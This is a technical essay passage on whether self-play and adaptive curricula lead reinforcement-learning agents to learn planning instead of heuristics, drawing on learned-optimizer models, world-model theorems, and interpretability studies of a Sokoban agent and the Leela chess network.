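Sutskever claimed in a 2017 email that self-play would push agents to become more intelligent "without bound", and Bailey and colleagues still write that in principle nothing bounds its learning. With self-written problems, the pressure is unbounded only in the sense that a proposer can keep finding problems the solver sometimes fails, so training can keep changing the solver indefinitely. The solver is trained to solve whatever the proposer writes next, which may be a theorem with six alternatives in its conclusion or the same polynomial question again.

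Theory gives no general guarantee that self-play will keep improving an agent. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) notes that most existing analyses concern adversaries, such as players in zero-sum games, whereas the proposer that writes problems and the prover that solves them partly cooperate. *Can Self-Play Keep Improving Itself?* (2026) considers a prover that may forget whatever it no longer practises. Whether its knowledge keeps growing depends on how much error remains after each round of training. Giving the curriculum one step of memory allows that growth to continue despite more error.

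Most of the remedies that worked also added something from outside the loop, such as theorems that people wanted proved, a rubric based on people's reading of bad problems, a program that computes the answer, or new data. In these experiments, how much the solver improved depended on those inputs as well as on the pressure to keep up with the proposer.

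## Why harder and more varied tasks might favour planning

A proposer or an opponent can keep changing an agent's network as long as it finds tasks that the agent sometimes fails, but those changes might only add heuristics. The argument that they lead to planning is roughly that heuristics fail on hard enough tasks, and when the tasks are also varied, learning a separate heuristic for each takes more training than learning to plan once. A network that plans would then earn more reward, so training would strengthen the planning. This is plausible, but each step depends on conditions that an adaptive curriculum doesn't automatically meet.

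### An invented example

Suppose each task in a fixed suite gives a reward of 1. An agent that relies on heuristics solves 99% of the tasks, while a planner solves all of them but takes two extra time steps to think. With a discount of 0.99 per step, the delay reduces the value of each success to about 0.98. The heuristic agent therefore averages 0.99 and the planner 0.98, so training on this suite favours heuristics even though the planner is more capable.

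Suppose an adaptive curriculum makes the tasks harder until heuristics solve only half of them. Whether this favours planning depends on why the new tasks are harder.

| Tasks | Heuristic agent solves | Heuristic agent earns | Planner solves | Planner earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed suite | 99% | 0.99 | 100% | 0.98 |
| Harder because they need foresight | 50% | 0.50 | 100% | 0.98 |
| Harder because they need faster reactions | 50% | 0.50 | 50% | 0.49 |

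Planning can improve on heuristics only in the tasks they fail, so it is favoured only if that share of tasks is large enough to outweigh its disadvantages. On a fixed suite, the share shrinks as the heuristics improve. A curriculum can keep the share at 50% by adding new tasks, but this favours planning only if planning solves them. A curriculum that scores tasks only by success rate gives coin tosses and padded theorems the same score as tasks that need foresight, if the agent succeeds at them equally often.

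Training, however, compares attempts by a single network rather than two finished agents. Suppose the network plans in one attempt out of ten and uses heuristics in the rest. On the tasks that need foresight, its mean reward is 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.548, so the planning attempts have an average advantage of +0.43. On the fixed suite, the mean is 0.989 and their average advantage is −0.009. Training on the harder tasks would therefore quickly make planning more common, while training on the fixed suite would slowly make it rarer. If the network never plans, training has no planning to reinforce.

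The example understates how much fixed suites can favour planning. A network could use heuristics on the 99% of tasks where they work and plan on the rest. It would average 0.9998 on the fixed suite, more than either agent, although it would have to recognise when its heuristics were about to fail. A fixed suite can also contain hard tasks from the start. If heuristics plateau at 50% on such a suite, planning has the same advantage there as in the curriculum. The curriculum differs in that it replaces tasks once heuristics do well on them.

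### Tuning during training or searching at run time

The AI researcher Richard Ngo said in a podcast interview with Filan (*First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*) that a system in a narrow domain can memorise a set of heuristics, but that long time horizons, a wide range of environments or a shortage of data call for something that "isn't just memorized". *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) presents a small mathematical model of a similar intuition.

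They measure optimisation power in bits, where each bit halves the number of candidates. Picking one plan out of 1,024 takes ten bits, for example. The training algorithm can do this work in advance by tuning the network's heuristics. Alternatively, the trained network can do it at run time, by searching for a good action in each new situation. A network that searches in this way is a learned optimizer, and planning is one form of such search. According to the model, training settles on the amount of run-time search

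x* = argmax (P − f(x))/N + x,

where

- N is the number of different situations, or instances, each of which needs a completely distinct policy;
- P is the total optimisation power of training in bits, roughly proportional to the number of training steps;
- x is the number of bits of search that the trained network performs in each instance;
- f(x) is the number of bits that training must spend to produce a network capable of that much search, and it can't exceed P;
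- argmax means that x* is the value of x that makes the expression largest.

Training must divide the P − f(x) bits left for heuristics among all N instances, but the network can apply all x bits from search to whichever instance it is facing.

Hubinger and colleagues don't specify f. Suppose that f(x) = x² and P = 10,000.

| Instances N | Search per instance, x* | Heuristics per instance | Total | Total with heuristics alone |
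|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |

With ten instances, search adds 0.25% to what heuristics achieve alone. With 100 it adds 25%, and with 200 it doubles the total. At 200 instances, the whole training budget goes into building the search, so more instances can't raise x*.

A bit of search helps in all N instances, while a bit of tuning helps in only one, so adding search is worthwhile until the next bit of it takes N bits of training. If x bits of search take f(x) = x² bits of training, the next bit takes about 2x, so the best choice is x = N/2.

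That answer doesn't depend on the training budget P. If P rises from 10,000 to 100,000 with 100 instances, x* stays at 50, but the heuristics in each instance grow from 75 bits to 975. Search then supplies 5% of the total, down from 40%. This counts against the claim that adaptive curricula favour planning, because one of their main effects is to let an agent keep learning longer. According to this model, longer training on equally varied tasks mostly produces better heuristics, unless building the search had already used up the budget.

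### Variety is not the same as difficulty

N measures the variety of tasks, not their difficulty. A stronger opponent in one narrow game makes winning harder, but doesn't necessarily put the agent in situations that require different policies.

Difficulty can still matter in combination with variety. Suppose an agent needs 90 bits to succeed in each of 100 instances. Heuristics alone supply 100 bits per instance, so the agent can succeed without searching. If the requirement rises to 110 bits, heuristics alone fall short, but the best mixture of heuristics and search supplies 125. With only ten instances, heuristics supply 1,000 bits per instance, so the same increase makes no difference. Rising difficulty should therefore favour planning most when the tasks are already too varied for heuristics to cover.

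Instances are hard to count, and Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of N is vague. In Go, a better opponent leads the game into unfamiliar positions, which might count as new instances, but one heuristic may handle thousands of positions. ACCEL's mazes all looked different, yet its agents could solve them with the left-hand rule, so for that rule they amounted to a single instance. If 100 tasks fall into ten families, each covered by its own heuristic, N is effectively 10, and x* falls from 50 to 5.

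Hubinger and colleagues also argue that search can be a compressed version of a complicated policy. In a maze with 1,000 junctions and two ways to turn at each, recording every turn takes up to 1,000 bits, while a search program is the same length for a maze of any size. If training favours short descriptions strongly enough, it might produce a general maze solver from a single maze. Planning could then arise from a very narrow, fixed suite of tasks, without variety or a curriculum. However, neural networks only tend towards simple solutions, and the simplest solution may again be a heuristic, such as the left-hand rule, which is shorter than any search program.

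*World Action Planner* (Zhang, Huang and Du, 2026) proves a related result about variety, for tasks that share the same dynamics but have different rewards, such as different jobs for one robot in one room. It compares two learners that each receive K training episodes. One imitates expert demonstrations, while the other explores, learns a world model and uses it to plan. Each demonstration teaches the imitator about only one task, so with C tasks it gets about K/C demonstrations of each. Everything the planner observes about the room improves the world model it uses for every task.

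The planner's guaranteed shortfall from the best possible return shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, apart from logarithmic factors, and doesn't depend on the number of tasks. The imitator's average shortfall in the worst case grows in proportion to the number of tasks, until it reaches the maximum. But planning wins only when there are enough tasks, roughly

C > H⁴SA/ε,

where H is the number of steps in an episode, S the number of states, A the number of actions and ε the shortfall that the designer will accept. With 10 steps, 100 states, 4 actions and an acceptable shortfall of 1 out of a possible 10, this gives four million tasks. The formula omits constants and comes from comparing worst-case bounds, so planning could win much sooner in practice.

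The planner must also be able to score outcomes on tasks it hasn't seen. If it has to learn each task's reward separately, it loses its advantage. Zhang and colleagues' proof shows that planning can be worth having when tasks are varied. But because they built the planner themselves, the proof doesn't show that reinforcement learning would produce planning inside a network.

### What an agent with many goals must know

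Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a stronger result in *General agents contain world models*. They showed that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals has a world model encoded in its behaviour, which a planner needs to compare possible futures. The proof makes no assumptions about the agent's architecture or training.

The agent receives a goal and chooses actions to achieve it. The depth of a goal, n, is the largest number of subgoals that it requires in sequence. For example, "unlock the door, fetch the part and repair the machine" has a depth of 3. A goal may include an alternative, such as "or alert an engineer". The failure rate, δ, limits how far the agent can fall short of the best possible one. If the best agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 achieves it at least 72% of the time.

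Let q be the true probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. If the agent's failure rate is at most δ on all goals of depth up to n, an observer can use its choices to calculate an estimate q̂ such that

|q̂ − q| ≤ √(2q(1−q) / ((n−1)(1−δ))).

For an event with probability q = 0.5 and an agent with a failure rate of 0.1, the maximum error in the agent's model is about 0.24 at goal depth 11 and 0.07 at depth 101. With a failure rate of 0.9, the maximum error at depth 101 is 0.22, so even an agent that often fails needs a fairly accurate model for deep goals. This doesn't hold for rare events. If q is 0.01 and the failure rate is 0.1, the maximum error at depth 101 is about 0.015, which is larger than q itself, so the agent may not have learned that the event can happen.

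In the proof, an observer offers the agent choices. Suppose a door opens 30% of the time when the agent pushes it. The observer gives the agent a goal it can achieve in either of two ways. If it starts with one action, the door must open at most k times in the next ten pushes. If it starts with another, the door must open more than k times. When k is 2, the second option has a 62% chance of success. When k is 3, the first has a 65% chance. A capable agent therefore switches from the second option to the first when k rises from 2 to 3, and from this the observer can infer that the door opens about three times in ten. More pushes give a more precise estimate.

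The theorem assumes a finite world in which the agent sees the full state, can eventually get from any state to any other, and faces fixed transition probabilities. It also assumes the agent always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. Real agents are unlikely to keep a low failure rate on every goal, so Richens and colleagues tested agents that didn't, in a random world with 20 states and five actions. At every depth, the agents did as badly as possible on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The estimated probabilities still had a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the depth n increased.

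The result doesn't extend to myopic agents, whose goals depend only on the next step. An agent choosing the door that is more likely to open only has to rank the doors, so it makes the same choice whether their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. Richens and colleagues proved that even an optimal myopic agent's choices may not narrow down the probabilities to any useful degree. Tasks that become harder by demanding better immediate reactions therefore needn't teach an agent how the world works, but goals that require longer sequences of steps do.

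### Newer versions of the theorem

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions, so the agent may now choose at random and see only part of the world's state. The failure rate has to be below one half, because an agent that fails half the time could answer every either-or question by tossing a coin. The guarantee is also weaker. At depth 101, with q = 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, the maximum error is about 0.12, compared with 0.07 in the original theorem.

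Cifuentes also showed that, for an agent that doesn't choose at random, goals with only two alternatives are enough to reveal the probabilities. The original proof used goals with a huge number of alternative sequences. The simpler goals make the theorem more relevant to real agents, which are more likely to be good at simple choices than at every goal anyone could write down.

*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) questions whether any realistic agent could satisfy the original condition at great depth. It considers agents that choose each action from the current state and the goal. For any failure rate below 1, unless such an agent is optimal, there is a goal on which it fails more often than that, though the goal may be very deep. Even if the agent can usually avoid a particular weakness, a goal can be designed to expose it.

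Lu and colleagues therefore test one transition at a time, meaning a particular action that leads from one state to another. If an agent does well on goals that depend only on that transition, its choices must reflect the transition's true probability. For q = 0.5, a depth of 101 and a failure rate of 0.1, the maximum error is about 0.04. The agent may know nothing about the rest of the world. A narrow curriculum could therefore give an agent an accurate model of the situations it practises and no model of anything else. This is consistent with KataGo's blind spot for large rings of stones.

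### A world model without planning

These theorems show that an agent's behaviour contains information about the world, but not that the agent uses this information to compare possible futures. Richens and colleagues say their result doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan.

Suppose an enormous lookup table lists the best action for every combination of goal and history. An agent that followed the table would satisfy the theorem, and an observer could calculate the world's probabilities from the agent's choices, but the agent would never predict or compare anything.

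Cifuentes gives a less artificial example. In the partially observable version of the proof, an optimal agent can make one informed choice at the first step and then move at random. Because there is no time limit, random movement eventually brings it back to the relevant state as often as the goal requires. The agent needs to know a probability to make the first choice, but it doesn't have to plan a route. Cifuentes suggests that rewarding speed might change the result.

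A lookup table for every possible goal would be impossibly large, because the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. A network of limited size that handled a large and unpredictable share of them would have to compress its knowledge, and planning with a world model is an efficient way to do this. This seems a better argument for planning than the theorem alone, but it is not a proof, because the theorem requires only a small subset of the goals, and a network could cover such a subset with memorised answers.

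The theorem also doesn't favour adaptive curricula over fixed suites, because it depends on what the agent can do, and a fixed suite with enough deep and varied goals could train an equally capable agent. In ordinary self-play, the agent has only one goal, to win. Its opponent can keep getting stronger without the agent ever having to pursue another goal, so the theorem doesn't imply that a strong Go player has a general model even of the game.

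### Whether training would find a planner

Gradient descent might fail to produce a planner even if one would earn much more reward than any set of heuristics, because it improves a network in small steps, most of which have to increase reward. Hubinger and colleagues call this the problem of reachability. A search procedure has to propose actions, predict and evaluate their results, and choose an action. If one of these parts is missing, the others may be useless.

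Their model can include this obstacle. Suppose that training has to use 3,000 of its 10,000 bits before search achieves anything, and that getting x bits of search takes another x² bits. Search is then worthwhile only when there are more than about 110 instances. This still assumes that training can compare the finished alternatives. Gradient descent would have to use those 3,000 bits with no increase in reward to guide it, so it might never reach the planner even with 200 instances.

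Ngo told Filan that it seems "really hard" for a network to learn something like AlphaZero's Monte Carlo tree search. He also warned against inferring what training will produce from what would score best. For example, dog breeding would in theory reward dogs for taking over the world, but in practice it doesn't push dogs' motivations in that direction.

An adaptive curriculum may help most at this point, because it can begin with tasks where looking one step ahead is useful, then introduce tasks that reward looking two or three steps ahead. Each addition to the search procedure would then be worthwhile on its own. POET's intermediate obstacle courses helped in a similar way, but its walkers learned to move rather than to plan. A curriculum that selects tasks by success rate also would not necessarily order them by how much foresight they need.

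Language models learn from a great deal of human writing that compares options and works through consequences, so some of their attempts at a problem probably include written planning from the start. Reinforcement learning can make those attempts more common without having to build a search procedure from scratch. The hypothetical network that plans in one attempt out of ten is therefore a more realistic description of a language model than of a game-playing network with random initial weights.

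### The price of searching

Search also takes time and computation whenever the network runs. A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead without skipping any means considering about 810,000 (30⁴) continuations. A network that chooses a move in a single pass has only a fixed number of layers for this. It could search selectively, but it would need good heuristics for choosing which moves to consider.

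Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on run time to favour heuristics, because training can do much of the computation in advance. They expect memory to favour search, because the network can store intermediate results and return to them. A language model that writes out its reasoning has this kind of memory, and more time to use it. Trainers who penalise long answers push it back towards heuristics. How heavily training penalises planning therefore depends on design decisions that are separate from whether the tasks adapt to the agent.

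Built-in search also reduces how much a network gains from learning to search. AlphaZero's tree search already compares possible continuations of a game, so its network gains less from learning to compare them internally than it would if it had to choose moves without the tree search. The systems that plan most visibly may therefore be poor places to look for learned planning.

### Easy and hard paths

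Ngo also doubts that a suitable environment is easy to find. Under what he calls the "easy paths" hypothesis, many environments would make a general intelligence far more successful than a narrow one and would let training reach it through a series of improvements. Under the "hard paths" hypothesis, such environments are rare. Both hypotheses are about general intelligence, which is broader than planning, but they bear on whether harder tasks lead to general planning or to skills that work only in one game.

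The history of AI is the main evidence against the idea that difficulty alone selects for general planning. Researchers once expected chess, Go and StarCraft to require general intelligence, but each time they ended up with a program that was good at one game. Self-play provided very strong opponents, yet the resulting skills stayed narrow.

Ngo argues that human evolution is not good evidence for easy paths to general intelligence, even though nobody designed our ancestors' environment to produce it. Only generally intelligent beings can ask the question, so they will always find that their own ancestors' environment was suitable, even if such environments are extremely rare. He imagines other animals having as many neurons as humans, without needing more energy, while their bodies stay the same. He expects that most species would evolve better versions of the abilities they already use,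 but that few would become able to do advanced mathematics, because they have little use for language or complex tools. His prediction is a guess, since no one can run the experiment, but it shows how competition could continue for a very long time without favouring general intelligence.

The writer Gwern objected that a lack of environments was not what held researchers back. No one had failed to solve Go because they lacked a simulator, and single agents still couldn't master all the standard Atari games, so adding more games wouldn't help. Ngo answered that better environments might still speed up progress towards general intelligence, even though some existing ones remained unsolved. He agreed that there was much less reason to think environments were the current bottleneck than to think they would matter over the coming decades. He also accepted that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model,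 was evidence that the environment mattered less than he had thought.

Gwern had a point when he questioned the need for adaptive curricula. A fixed suite of tasks rewards improvement until it is solved, so researchers don't need to keep raising the difficulty before then. This objection is now weaker for suites that current language models have nearly mastered. But language models have become much more general since that exchange, which makes the hard-paths hypothesis less convincing. Much of that generality came from human text that wasn't adapted to their abilities, so it is only weak evidence for self-play.

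Companies now spend heavily on reinforcement learning environments. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, doubts that better environments will speed up AI progress beyond its existing trend. It argues that the trend already reflects companies moving effort to whatever seems most useful, and that the effort put into environments would come from other work that was nearly as valuable. This forecast does not address whether such environments would change how models solve problems.

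### Heuristics that keep improving

In the invented example, the heuristic agent stays fixed, but a real one would improve. When a curriculum reduces its success rate to 50%, training can raise the rate by correcting a heuristic or adding another, and the curriculum then makes the tasks harder again. Each time, adding a heuristic may require a smaller change from gradient descent than building a working planner, even if the planner would make all later changes unnecessary.

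How long an agent can keep relying on heuristics depends on the tasks. The Generals.io agent may have beaten a planning bot with heuristics alone. Heuristics can be sophisticated, and a network can learn to recognise a dangerous position without working out how the danger would unfold, just as an experienced driver slows down before a blind corner.

Heuristics should fail sooner when the agent faces combinations of subgoals it has never practised, because it can't rely on having learned the right response to each one. A curriculum that varied the goals, lengthened the sequences and kept testing new combinations would come closest to the conditions in the theoretical arguments. Most methods that only keep the success rate near one half don't do this deliberately. An agent with a good enough heuristic gets the same reward as one that plans, so researchers have to look inside the network, or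 test it on carefully chosen new tasks, to find out which it has learned to do.

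## Planning found inside trained networks

Researchers often begin looking for planning by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts some fact, such as where an agent will move later, from a network's activations. Activations are the intermediate numbers a network computes as it processes its input. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. Researchers therefore also make causal interventions, changing the activations to check whether the agent's behaviour changes as expected. The clearest evidence of learned planning from these methods comes from the puzzle game Sokoban and from chess.

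### A Sokoban agent that gains from waiting

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid but can't pull them, so one push into a corner can make the level unsolvable. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network on levels with four boxes using ordinary reinforcement learning, with no world model or search procedure. The network's memory has the same layout as the board, with a separate set of activations for each square. In the version that most later studies examined, the network runs its three layers three times before every action. It also keeps its memory from one step to the next, so a calculation can continue over several steps.

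After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99% of unseen levels. Guez and colleagues then added up to ten steps at the start of each level during which the network's actions had no effect. This raised its success rate on a harder set of levels by about 5%. A fixed rule that mapped each board straight to an action would not benefit from the extra steps, so the network seems to have used them for further computation. A simpler network, whose memory wasn't laid out like the board, solved 74% of the ordinary levels and did not benefit from the extra steps.

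These results suggest planning, but Guez and colleagues deliberately defined it by what the agent does rather than by how the network works. A complicated set of heuristics might produce the same behaviour.

### Plans that researchers could read and change

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside a network of the same design. They trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, whether the agent would step onto it again and, if so, from which direction. They also trained probes to predict whether the agent would push a box off the square and, if so, which way.

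The probes for box pushes were accurate, with an F1 score of 0.93 or 0.94 for each of the four directions in the network's second layer. The F1 score combines the share of real pushes a probe finds with the share of its predictions that are right, and its maximum is 1. Probes given the same small patch of the board instead of the network's activations scored only 0.40 to 0.42. When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions on the board as arrows, the arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

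To test whether the agent used these routes, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a longer one. They altered the activations to mark the short route as unused and to point the agent, or a box, towards the longer one. They counted an intervention as a success if the agent solved the level by the longer route. For comparison, they also altered the activations by a similar amount in random directions.

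| Layer altered | Agent walks the longer route | Random change | Box takes the longer route | Random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random changes worked surprisingly often, and their success rate varied widely between directions. But the intended changes succeeded much more often in every layer, which is good evidence that the agent acts on the plan the probes decode.

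In another set of levels, one box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target earns an immediate reward but blocks the corridor. The trained agent solved none of the 200 levels when it had no time to wait, but solved the vast majority when given enough waiting steps. It seems to plan the greedy push at first and drop it once the plan reaches far enough ahead.

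Bush and colleagues also saved a copy of the network every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. Copies whose plans could be read more accurately by probes also tended to gain more from waiting. This is a correlation, but it links the internal plans to the behaviour that first suggested planning.

In the examples studied, the plan grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, along several routes at once. Computer scientists call this bidirectional search, which is often efficient because each side covers only part of the distance. The agent also sometimes extended a route until it met an obstacle, then switched to another. The resemblance to a search algorithm is based on selected examples, though, and a later study of the network's connections gives firmer evidence.

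### Pacing up and down

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own copy of the network. Their probe predicted more than 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. The agent also sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, usually at the start of a level. Every step slightly reduces the agent's reward, so the circling looks like a mistake.

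The agent had probably learned to circle to gain time for planning. The accuracy of its plan improved by 0.96 percentage points per step during these circles, compared with 0.60 at similar moments in other levels. When the researchers forced it to wait for six steps first, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. When they trained new networks with a smaller penalty for standing still than for walking, those networks stood still for many of these steps.

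Yet Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search in the usual sense of generating several plans, estimating the value of each and choosing the best. They found no estimate of each plan's value in the activations, and the network did not need more waiting steps on levels where a standard search program had to examine more positions.

### How a plan grows

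Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the procedure from the network's connections. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square. A channel is one of these numbers across the whole board, so the three layers have 96 channels in total. They identified 59 of these as path channels, which store future moves. In a channel for pushes to the right, for example, a high value on a square means a box there will go right.

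The network builds a plan in roughly four stages:

1. It marks a few possible moves next to the boxes, the targets and the agent.
2. Connections between the channels extend these marks one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Stronger connections continue in a straight line and weaker ones turn a corner.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The same connections carry these back along the route, which erases its last few moves and lets another route emerge.
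4. Where two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one survives.

To test the labels, the researchers erased what the channels had stored from earlier steps. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels the network solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 path channels chosen at random reduced it by 41.3%. In a level with two equally good routes, cutting the connections through which the channels suppress one another left both routes active. The researchers found the same main components in four other networks they trained separately.

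The extension connections are part of a world model, because they encode how a push changes a box's position. Whether the procedure counts as planning depends on how much the network compares routes. It represents competing routes, discards those that run into walls and selects one of the rest, but it doesn't seem to calculate each route's length. It usually selects the shorter route because that one connects the box and target first.

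Taufeeque and colleagues argue that this makes the network a learned optimizer. This is mostly compatible with their conclusion a year earlier that the network did not search, though the two seem to conflict. The network represents several possible futures and selects among them, but it has no list of complete plans with a score for each. That is a limited form of planning, and reinforcement learning produced it without anyone writing a search procedure.

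### Fixed levels were enough

These agents' training was not adaptive. Bush's agent and the agents in both of Taufeeque's studies trained on the same fixed collection of 900,000 randomly generated levels, published by Guez and colleagues. The collection also has medium and hard sets, made up of levels that earlier agents had failed to solve in ten attempts. The later studies used those sets to test their agents and to train some of the probes, but not to train the agents.

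An adaptive curriculum is therefore not necessary for planning. Planning can also develop before an agent has nearly mastered its levels with heuristics. In Bush's agent, the internal plans largely formed within the first 50 million of its 250 million training steps. In Taufeeque's 2024 network, most of the gain from waiting appeared within 70 million steps. The gain then held steady on hard levels but slowly shrank on medium ones. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that the network had developed better heuristics for when to take its time. If so, longer training on the same levels changed how much the network relied on extra planning, without removing the ability.

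Planning should be worthwhile in Sokoban even on a fixed suite, because the layouts are too varied to memorise, early mistakes can be permanent, and the reward for finishing a level is large. When Guez and colleagues trained networks on only 1,000 levels, they solved a smaller share of levels than networks trained on a larger set, even on levels they had practised. The researchers attribute this to a "natural curriculum" in large random collections, which contain enough easy levels for an agent to progress towards harder ones. A large fixed suite can thus provide some of the gradual increase in difficulty that an adaptive curriculum is designed to provide.

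The network's design also mattered, since the simpler network, trained on the same task, did not gain from waiting. Adaptive levels might have produced planning sooner, or in networks less suited to it. We can't tell from these studies, because none of them trained the same network with and without adaptive levels.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess program modelled on AlphaZero. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied its neural network without the tree search. The network has 109 million parameters and chooses a move in a single pass, but still reaches a rating above 2,600 on the website Lichess.

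The researchers wanted positions in which heuristics would probably fail, so from 900,000 chess puzzles they kept about 22,500 that the network solved and a smaller version did not. Each has a single best line of play, in which the player moves, the opponent replies and the player moves again. If the network looks ahead, its choice of first move should depend on information about the third move.

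The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so Jenner and colleagues could test this by changing one square's activations at a time. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered position with a different best move, then copied activations from the altered position into the original. In the tenth layer, copying the activations for the square where the third move would land had an effect equivalent to reducing the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. For the most influential of the other squares, leaving out the altered square and the one where the first move lands, the effect was equivalent to a reduction from 50% to only about 37%.

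They also found a component that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square, using one of about 1.5 million numbers of the same kind in the network. Setting that number to zero made the correct move much less likely in over 10% of the puzzles. A probe predicted the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for probes on an untrained copy of the network.

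This is strong evidence of look-ahead, at least in positions that call for it. But the puzzles were a selected 2.5% of the original set, and the experiments followed only the best line. They did not test whether the network compares several lines, which planning requires. A follow-up, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025), provides some evidence that the same network considers more than one sequence of moves. It also found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though how far it looks ahead varies greatly with the position.

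### What the chess networks copied

Jenner and colleagues explain that the Leela network they studied learned by imitating an earlier network's tree searches in self-play games. The opponents in those games had improved along with the earlier network, but they did not adapt to the later one. The later network's training target was the output of the tree search, a planner that engineers had written.

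The result is therefore weak evidence that competition produces planning, but it shows that a network can learn to look ahead by copying a program that searches. A built-in search reduces the network's own need to plan, but in some positions looking ahead internally may be the best way to predict the search's output.

In 2024, Ruoss and colleagues trained another chess network, a transformer, without self-play. It learned from evaluations that Stockfish produced by searching, rather than from games against an opponent that improved as it did, and it plays without search. Its play arguably approaches grandmaster level, and Jenner and colleagues describe it as similar in design and strength to Leela's network.

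Self-play is evidently not needed for chess at that level, but we can't tell from the network's strength how it chooses its moves. It may have learned to look ahead from Stockfish's evaluations, or it may recognise patterns that usually accompany good evaluations. Given their findings, Jenner and colleagues think it possible that this network also looks ahead internally, though they did not test for it.

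### When the network finds the move and rejects it

A network can look ahead and still play the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela's network would choose after each of its 15 layers if the later layers contributed nothing. In many puzzles, the correct move was the top choice at a middle or late layer, but the final output was a different move. Using nearly the same selection rules as Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. Almost half of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate.

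Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner's experiments on the forgotten puzzles and found similar patterns with somewhat smaller effects, so the look-ahead was still working. The error arose later in the network, where the last layers increasingly favoured safe positions. This preference is sensible in most games but wrong in these puzzles. In 87% of them, the winning line involves giving up material, and in 68% the network chose a quiet move instead.

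The researchers altered the activations in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the altered network newly solved 519 but failed 129 it had solved before, so the preference for safety had helped in some positions.

The training target doesn't explain the failure, because when Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that normally supplies it, the search gave an average of 93.1% of its visits to the correct move. The puzzles probably never came up in training, so the network played the way that had worked in ordinary games.

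A planner and a set of heuristics can therefore exist in the same network and favor different moves. A curriculum could strengthen the look-ahead without making it determine the final move. To do both, it would need to include enough positions where the heuristics fail, and ordinary games between cautious copies of the agent might supply few of them. KataGo's blind spot for large rings of stones shows that self-play can leave a bad rule uncorrected for a long time.

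### The case for collections of heuristics

Other evidence suggests that networks often work without any general procedure. Sandmann and colleagues cite work by Nikankin and colleagues (2025), who found that neural networks can solve arithmetic problems with collections of heuristics instead of a general algorithm. This is surprising because arithmetic has simple, exact procedures that work for numbers of any size, but rough rules can also combine to give an exact answer. For example, if one rule limits the answer to the numbers from 150 to 159 and another requires it to end in 4, only 154 is left, even though neither rule performs the addition.

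Jenner and colleagues give reasons to expect the same in chess. Networks of this type tend to add up the results of many shallow calculations and improve their prediction a little at each layer. A network could also learn to recognize a good knight fork, in which one knight attacks two pieces at once, without working out what happens afterwards.

Leela's network does show a progression of this kind. In one puzzle, it favoured queen moves in the early layers, then captures, then checks, and chose the winning knight sacrifice only in the final output. Across whole games, the moves that Sandmann and colleagues read from successive layers rose in rating from 609 after the first layer to 1,670 after the second-to-last and 2,268 at the end. Much of the network's skill could come from increasingly good heuristics, with look-ahead contributing mainly in sharp positions.

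Researchers found look-ahead in chess networks partly by choosing positions in which simple rules fail. This is a reasonable way to show that a network can look ahead, but it doesn't show how often the network does so. The arithmetic result is a reason not to assume that a difficult task, even one with a neat algorithm, will make a network learn a general method. It doesn't count against the Sokoban findings, where researchers traced the plan through the connections that build it.

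### Planners for one game

The Sokoban procedure works outside its training levels. The original agents handled up to seven boxes after training with four. After replacing their network's output stage and strengthening its extension connections, Taufeeque and colleagues got it to solve a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained on 10 × 10 boards. But these are all Sokoban levels, and the path channels represent pushes and steps on a grid, while the extension connections encode what happens to a box when the agent pushes it.

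Leela's look-ahead is just as specialised. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 components that follow a knight's moves, 27 that follow a bishop's and 29 that follow a rook's. These seem to help the network compute the consequences of a future move, but they would be little use in a game with other pieces.

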